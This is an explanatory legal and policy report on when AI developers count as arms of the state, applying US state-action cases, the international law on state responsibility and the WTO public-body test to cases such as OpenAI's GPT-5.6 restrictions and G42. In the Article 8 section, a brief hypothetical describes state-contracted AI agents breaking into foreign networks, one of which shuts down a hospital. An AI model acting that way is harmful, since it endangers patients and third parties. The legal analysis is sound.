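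A government can reduce the harm from any one supplier by making it easier to switch to another. Tran uses the term "retained option value" for whether a workable alternative survives after an institution has committed itself to a technology. Britain, which also set up a £500 million sovereign AI fund in 2026, is paying for work that would make switching easier. In December it hired the defence company Arondite to develop a way for military systems to take in new AI models without replacing the systems. Another company, Doubleword, has 18 months to make models cheaper to run on the national computers, and will compare open and closed models on cost, speed and energy use. A ministry that lost one model could use these tools to move to another much faster, though Isambard-AI, the largest of the national computers, would still depend on Nvidia chips.

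## Tests for when a firm acts as an arm of the state

The Emirati national security adviser chairs G42, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. In both cases, it matters legally whether the firm acted for itself or for the state.

If an American firm's act counts as "state action", the people it harms can invoke constitutional rights against the firm that otherwise apply only against government. If international law attributes the act to a state, that state must answer for it to other states. If trade law treats the firm as a "public body", cheap goods or loans it supplies can count as subsidies, which importing countries may offset with extra duties.

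### Coercion and encouragement in US law

The leading U.S. case on private decisions is the Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). Private nursing homes in New York cared for patients on Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. When a home decided that a patient no longer needed expensive care, it could move the patient somewhere cheaper. Patients argued that the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to follow fair procedures before taking away liberty or property, entitled them to notice and a hearing first.

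They lost by seven votes to two. New York licensed the homes, subsidised them, paid the medical bills of more than 90% of their patients and could penalise homes that kept people unnecessarily. But doctors and administrators made each decision by applying medical standards that the state had not written. The Court held that a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used "coercive power" or given such "significant encouragement" that the law must treat the choice as the state's, and that approving the decision afterwards is not enough.

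Justice William Brennan, dissenting, thought New York's rules left the doctors little choice. The state made them score each patient on an official form, and in his view the cheaper level of care existed only to save the state money. The majority answered that a doctor could override the score. The same argument could arise over AI testing. A developer still makes its own decision if it weighs a government test result alongside its own evidence, but not if it must withhold any model above an official score.

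The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Some rules required railways to test staff after major accidents. Others allowed, but did not require, railways to test staff who had broken safety rules. Unions challenged both kinds of test as searches under the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government but not private employers.

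The required tests were easy to classify, because a railway that tests its staff under legal compulsion is acting as the government's agent. The Court reached the same result for the optional tests because of four features of the rules:

- They overrode state laws and union agreements that stood in the way of testing.
- They gave the federal railway agency a right to the samples and results.
- They forbade railways to bargain away their power to test.
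- They required a railway to take any employee who refused a test off safety-related work.

The unions still lost, because the Court found the tests reasonable. Proving state action only allows a constitutional claim to begin.

*Skinner* helps in judging when an AI developer that reviews its users' conversations is acting for the state. OpenAI, for example, chose to have its staff review chats that seem to plan violence. If Congress gave the FBI a right to the results and overrode the company's privacy promises, the reviews would start to resemble the optional railway tests in that case, even if no law required them.

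### A corporation the government creates and controls

Some corporations are so close to the government that everything they do is state action. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron sued the passenger railway Amtrak for rejecting his political display for a billboard at Pennsylvania Station in New York. The statute that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency, but eight U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes.

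The Court relied on three facts together: Congress had created Amtrak by a special law, it had done so to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of the directors. The president named six of the eight directors whom the board did not choose itself. By contrast, he named only three of the 15 directors of Comsat, a privately funded satellite company that Congress had set up. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that if forming a corporation were enough to escape the Constitution, a state could bring back racial segregation by running its trains through a company.

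The U.S. Supreme Court explained that Congress's disclaimer of federal agency status for Amtrak determines whether ordinary statutes on federal agencies apply to it, but cannot determine what constitutional rights people have against it. In 2015 the Court applied the same reasoning when Amtrak helped a federal agency write performance standards for trains, and gave more weight to actual federal control than to the disclaimer.

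Intel would not meet the *Lebron* test, because the government holds only a passive minority stake. General Motors probably would not have met it after the 2008 crisis either, because Scalia distinguished Amtrak from a private company whose shares the government owns for a time. A national AI laboratory that Congress created and the president's appointees ran would almost certainly meet the test. If its chatbot refused to discuss a political subject, users could challenge the refusal under the First Amendment, which they cannot do when OpenAI or Google makes the same choice. The Sanders levy would be a harder case, because a public fund would hold half of each company's shares indefinitely, but Congress would not have created the companies.

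### Responsibility between states

Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, private conduct does not normally count as the state's, but Articles 5, 8 and 11 set out exceptions. The commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed the articles in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts treat the main ones as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The United Nations publishes the articles with the commission's commentary and extracts from cases that cite them.

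**Article 5** covers a firm that the law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The firm's act is the state's if the firm was using that authority at the time. In the commentary's example of a railway with police powers, an arrest by its officers is an act of the state, but selling a ticket is not. Ownership is not decisive, and nobody has to show that officials controlled the act.

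In *Hyatt v. Iran* (1985), a tribunal treated a charitable foundation as a public body. Iran had established the foundation and closely controlled it, and its powers included identifying property for seizure. The commission thought Article 5 would in any case have covered how the foundation managed the property. A government that gave an AI company the power to decide visa applications would create a similar case. A law that gives powers to citizens in general does not meet the test, so the duty in China's National Intelligence Law to assist intelligence work would probably not turn every Chinese company into a public authority.

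**Article 8** covers a firm that acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The standard for control comes from *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped them organise and choose targets. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for this support, but not for all the contras' abuses. For that, Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

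The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia disagreed in *Tadić* (1999). It thought "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. It was concerned that a higher standard would let governments use private groups for unlawful work and then disown them. In 2007, when the International Court of Justice considered whether Serbia was responsible for the Srebrenica massacre, it kept to its own test and required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation.

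Suppose a government pays a company to run AI agents that break into foreign networks, and one agent shuts down a hospital. Under the *Nicaragua* test, the victim's government must link officials to that specific operation. Under the *Tadić* test, if it applied to companies, proof that officials helped plan and supervise the whole campaign might be enough. The *Nicaragua* test protects a government from blame for a contractor's private crimes, but it is very hard to meet when the instructions are secret.

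State-owned companies get no special treatment under Article 8. When Iran's national oil company seized a foreign firm's property, the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to order it. Iran was held responsible in other cases, where there was evidence that it had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

**Article 11** covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own. In November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. At first Iran was responsible only for failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini had announced that the occupation would continue and other authorities had carried out his policy, the International Court of Justice treated the occupation as an act of the Iranian state.

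A state does not adopt a private act as its own merely by praising it or benefiting from it. When unknown people kidnapped a war crimes suspect who ended up in the hands of NATO-led peacekeepers in Bosnia, judges called the peacekeepers a "mere beneficiary". A private hack of a rival's AI laboratory would not become the state's act just because a minister welcomed it, but it probably would if the government publicly claimed the operation and ordered it to continue.

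### The trade law test

The World Trade Organization's rules on subsidies apply to help from a government or "any public body". In 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body had to decide what "public body" meant in a dispute over US duties on Chinese steel pipe, tyres and woven sacks. The United States argued that state-owned companies had supplied the makers of these goods with cheap materials and loans. A lower panel had accepted that a company was a public body if the government controlled it, for example through majority ownership.

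The Appellate Body rejected that test. It held that a public body is one that "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". The United States lost on the steel and rubber suppliers because the Commerce Department had relied mainly on majority ownership to classify them. It won on the banks because the Department had evidence that Chinese law required them to lend in line with state industrial policy and that the government appointed their chief executives.

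American officials have objected ever since that the test lets governments subsidise industry through companies they own but have given no formal powers. The objection is persuasive for a country where officials often direct companies without passing a law. But a test based on ownership alone would make every state-owned company a public body, including those that trade on ordinary commercial terms. The Appellate Body has heard no appeals since late 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new members.

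A subsidy can also come from a private company if the government "entrusts or directs" the company to provide it. This was an issue in a 2005 dispute over whether South Korea had arranged for creditors of the memory-chip maker Hynix to rescue it.

### Why the answers differ

In *Blum*, *Skinner* and Article 8 cases, a judge examines a particular act or programme, so the same company may act for the state in one instance and for itself in another. Article 5 covers functions that the state has delegated, such as policing. *Lebron* and the WTO's public-body test apply to the organisation as a whole. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished between the act and the organisation in her *Lebron* dissent. She would have asked whether the government was responsible for Amtrak's rejection of the display, and she concluded that Amtrak had made a private business decision.

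The tests also serve different purposes. Constitutional courts try to stop governments from evading people's rights while leaving private parties free to make choices that a government could not. International courts decide when one state is responsible to another for a wrong. Trade judges try to catch disguised subsidies without penalising ordinary business. A Chinese state bank can therefore be a public body when it makes a cheap loan, even though China would not be internationally responsible for everything the bank did.

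The table applies the tests to four cases. "Does not apply" means that the US Constitution does not bind the foreign government in question.

| Case | US state action | International attribution | WTO public body | Missing fact that could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 on request | Close, but probably private | Arguable as "instructions", with no obvious breach of another state's rights | No | Whether officials could veto customers or threatened consequences |
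| A model runs under contract in military systems | The military's use is state action; the developer's design choices are probably private | The same division | No | Whether the developer's staff help to run operations |
| A Chinese lab has a small state shareholding | Does not apply | Private, unless officials instructed the act | Probably not | An official order for the act, or a mandate to carry out state policy |
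| G42 | Does not apply | Presumed separate from the state | Possible, but unproven | A government mandate, or proof that Sheikh Tahnoon gave an order on the state's behalf |

The argument for state action is stronger in the GPT-5.6 case than in *Blum*, because officials asked for the restriction that customers would challenge, whereas New York never asked a nursing home to move a particular patient. The evidence of coercion is mixed, but if officials approved customers one by one, a court could more easily find that the government chose them.

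A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with a model, even if they exceed their orders. It would still be responsible for an unlawful strike if a private company had trained the software. Whether the state is also responsible for the developer's own conduct would become a serious question if the developer's engineers worked beside officers during an operation. The US Supreme Court has recognised, in a passage quoted by the NYCLU, a New York civil liberties group, that a private party can become a state actor through willing "joint activity" with officials.

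The state's shareholding may be the least useful fact for deciding whether the Chinese lab acts as an arm of the state. The lab's chatbot avoids certain political answers because the regulator's standard requires it to. By the logic of *Skinner*, that requirement would make the filtering state action even if the state held no shares in the lab.

### Private in law but not independent

The companies and groups in these cases often depended heavily on a government and still counted as private. New York paid for the care of nine in ten of the nursing-home patients, and the contras relied on American money and weapons. The courts' reason was that the government had not made the specific decisions at issue, or that nobody had proved it had.

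Governments often influence companies in ways these tests do not cover. A company that expects to need an export licence next year may drop a plan before anyone asks it to. Article 8 does not apply because no official gave an instruction, and no official coerced or encouraged the choice in the sense of *Blum*. The decision is legally private, even though the company would have decided differently if the government had less power over it.

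Someone who depends on the state can still act independently of it. In *Polk County v. Dodson* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a public defender employed by the state does not act for it when she represents a client, because her professional duties require her to oppose the prosecution. AI developers have no equivalent profession with its own rules and discipline. A company's safety policy is a weaker safeguard of independence, because the company can rewrite it under pressure.

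Three practical questions can help to judge independence where the legal tests stop. They are this report's own synthesis and have no legal standing.

1. **Who made the decision?** The best evidence is what the company planned before officials became involved. By that measure, officials changed at least the scale of the GPT-5.6 launch.
2. **Could the firm have refused?** A legal right to refuse counts for more if someone has used it. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon and DeepSeek gave up training on Huawei's chips, but no leading Chinese lab is known to have refused to censor political answers.
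3. **What would refusal have cost?** G42 could lawfully have kept its Huawei equipment, but it would have risked losing the American chips on which its business depended.

The answers are matters of degree and can differ from one decision to the next. The state involved can also be a foreign one, as when G42 came under pressure from Washington rather than Abu Dhabi. The third answer is usually the least certain, because a company that complies never finds out what would have happened if it had refused. How officials treated a competitor that did refuse is some guide, though they may have had other reasons for punishing it.

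### Hybrid sovereignty

The political scientist Swati Srivastava argues in *Hybrid Sovereignty in World Politics* (2022) that the line between public and private authority has never been as clear as legal theory suggests. She contrasts "idealized sovereignty", in which the state alone holds supreme authority, with "lived sovereignty", in which states and private organisations exercise it together. Her historical example is the English East India Company, and Singh and Reuel cite her work on it. By the 19th century the company had its own army and collected taxes. It had shareholders, but it governed territory under a royal charter and, later, growing supervision by Parliament.

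On this view, there may be no single answer to whether OpenAI or the White House limited GPT-5.6. Officials had the authority to make OpenAI take a request seriously, and OpenAI had the model, the customer list and the technical means to restrict access, so neither could have run the restricted launch alone. This view also fits Microsoft's agreement with G42, in which a company enforces promises that serve American foreign policy.

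The objection is that shared authority makes it easy for everyone to avoid blame. OpenAI attributed the GPT-5.6 limits to the government's request, while a White House official attributed such decisions to the companies. Srivastava also studied Blackwater, the security company whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007 while working for the US State Department. An American jury convicted four of the guards seven years later, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. If a court accepted "it was a hybrid" as a defense, victims could find that neither the company nor the government owed them anything.

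Srivastava's account of shared power describes how power works, however, and need not excuse anyone. Each party to a joint act can be fully responsible for its own part. The International Court of Justice took this approach when it held the United States responsible for supporting the contras without attributing all their crimes to it, and when it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy before Iran adopted the occupation. For GPT-5.6, the government would have to justify its request, and OpenAI would have to justify its decision to comply. They can do this only if both keep a record of who asked for what and who agreed.
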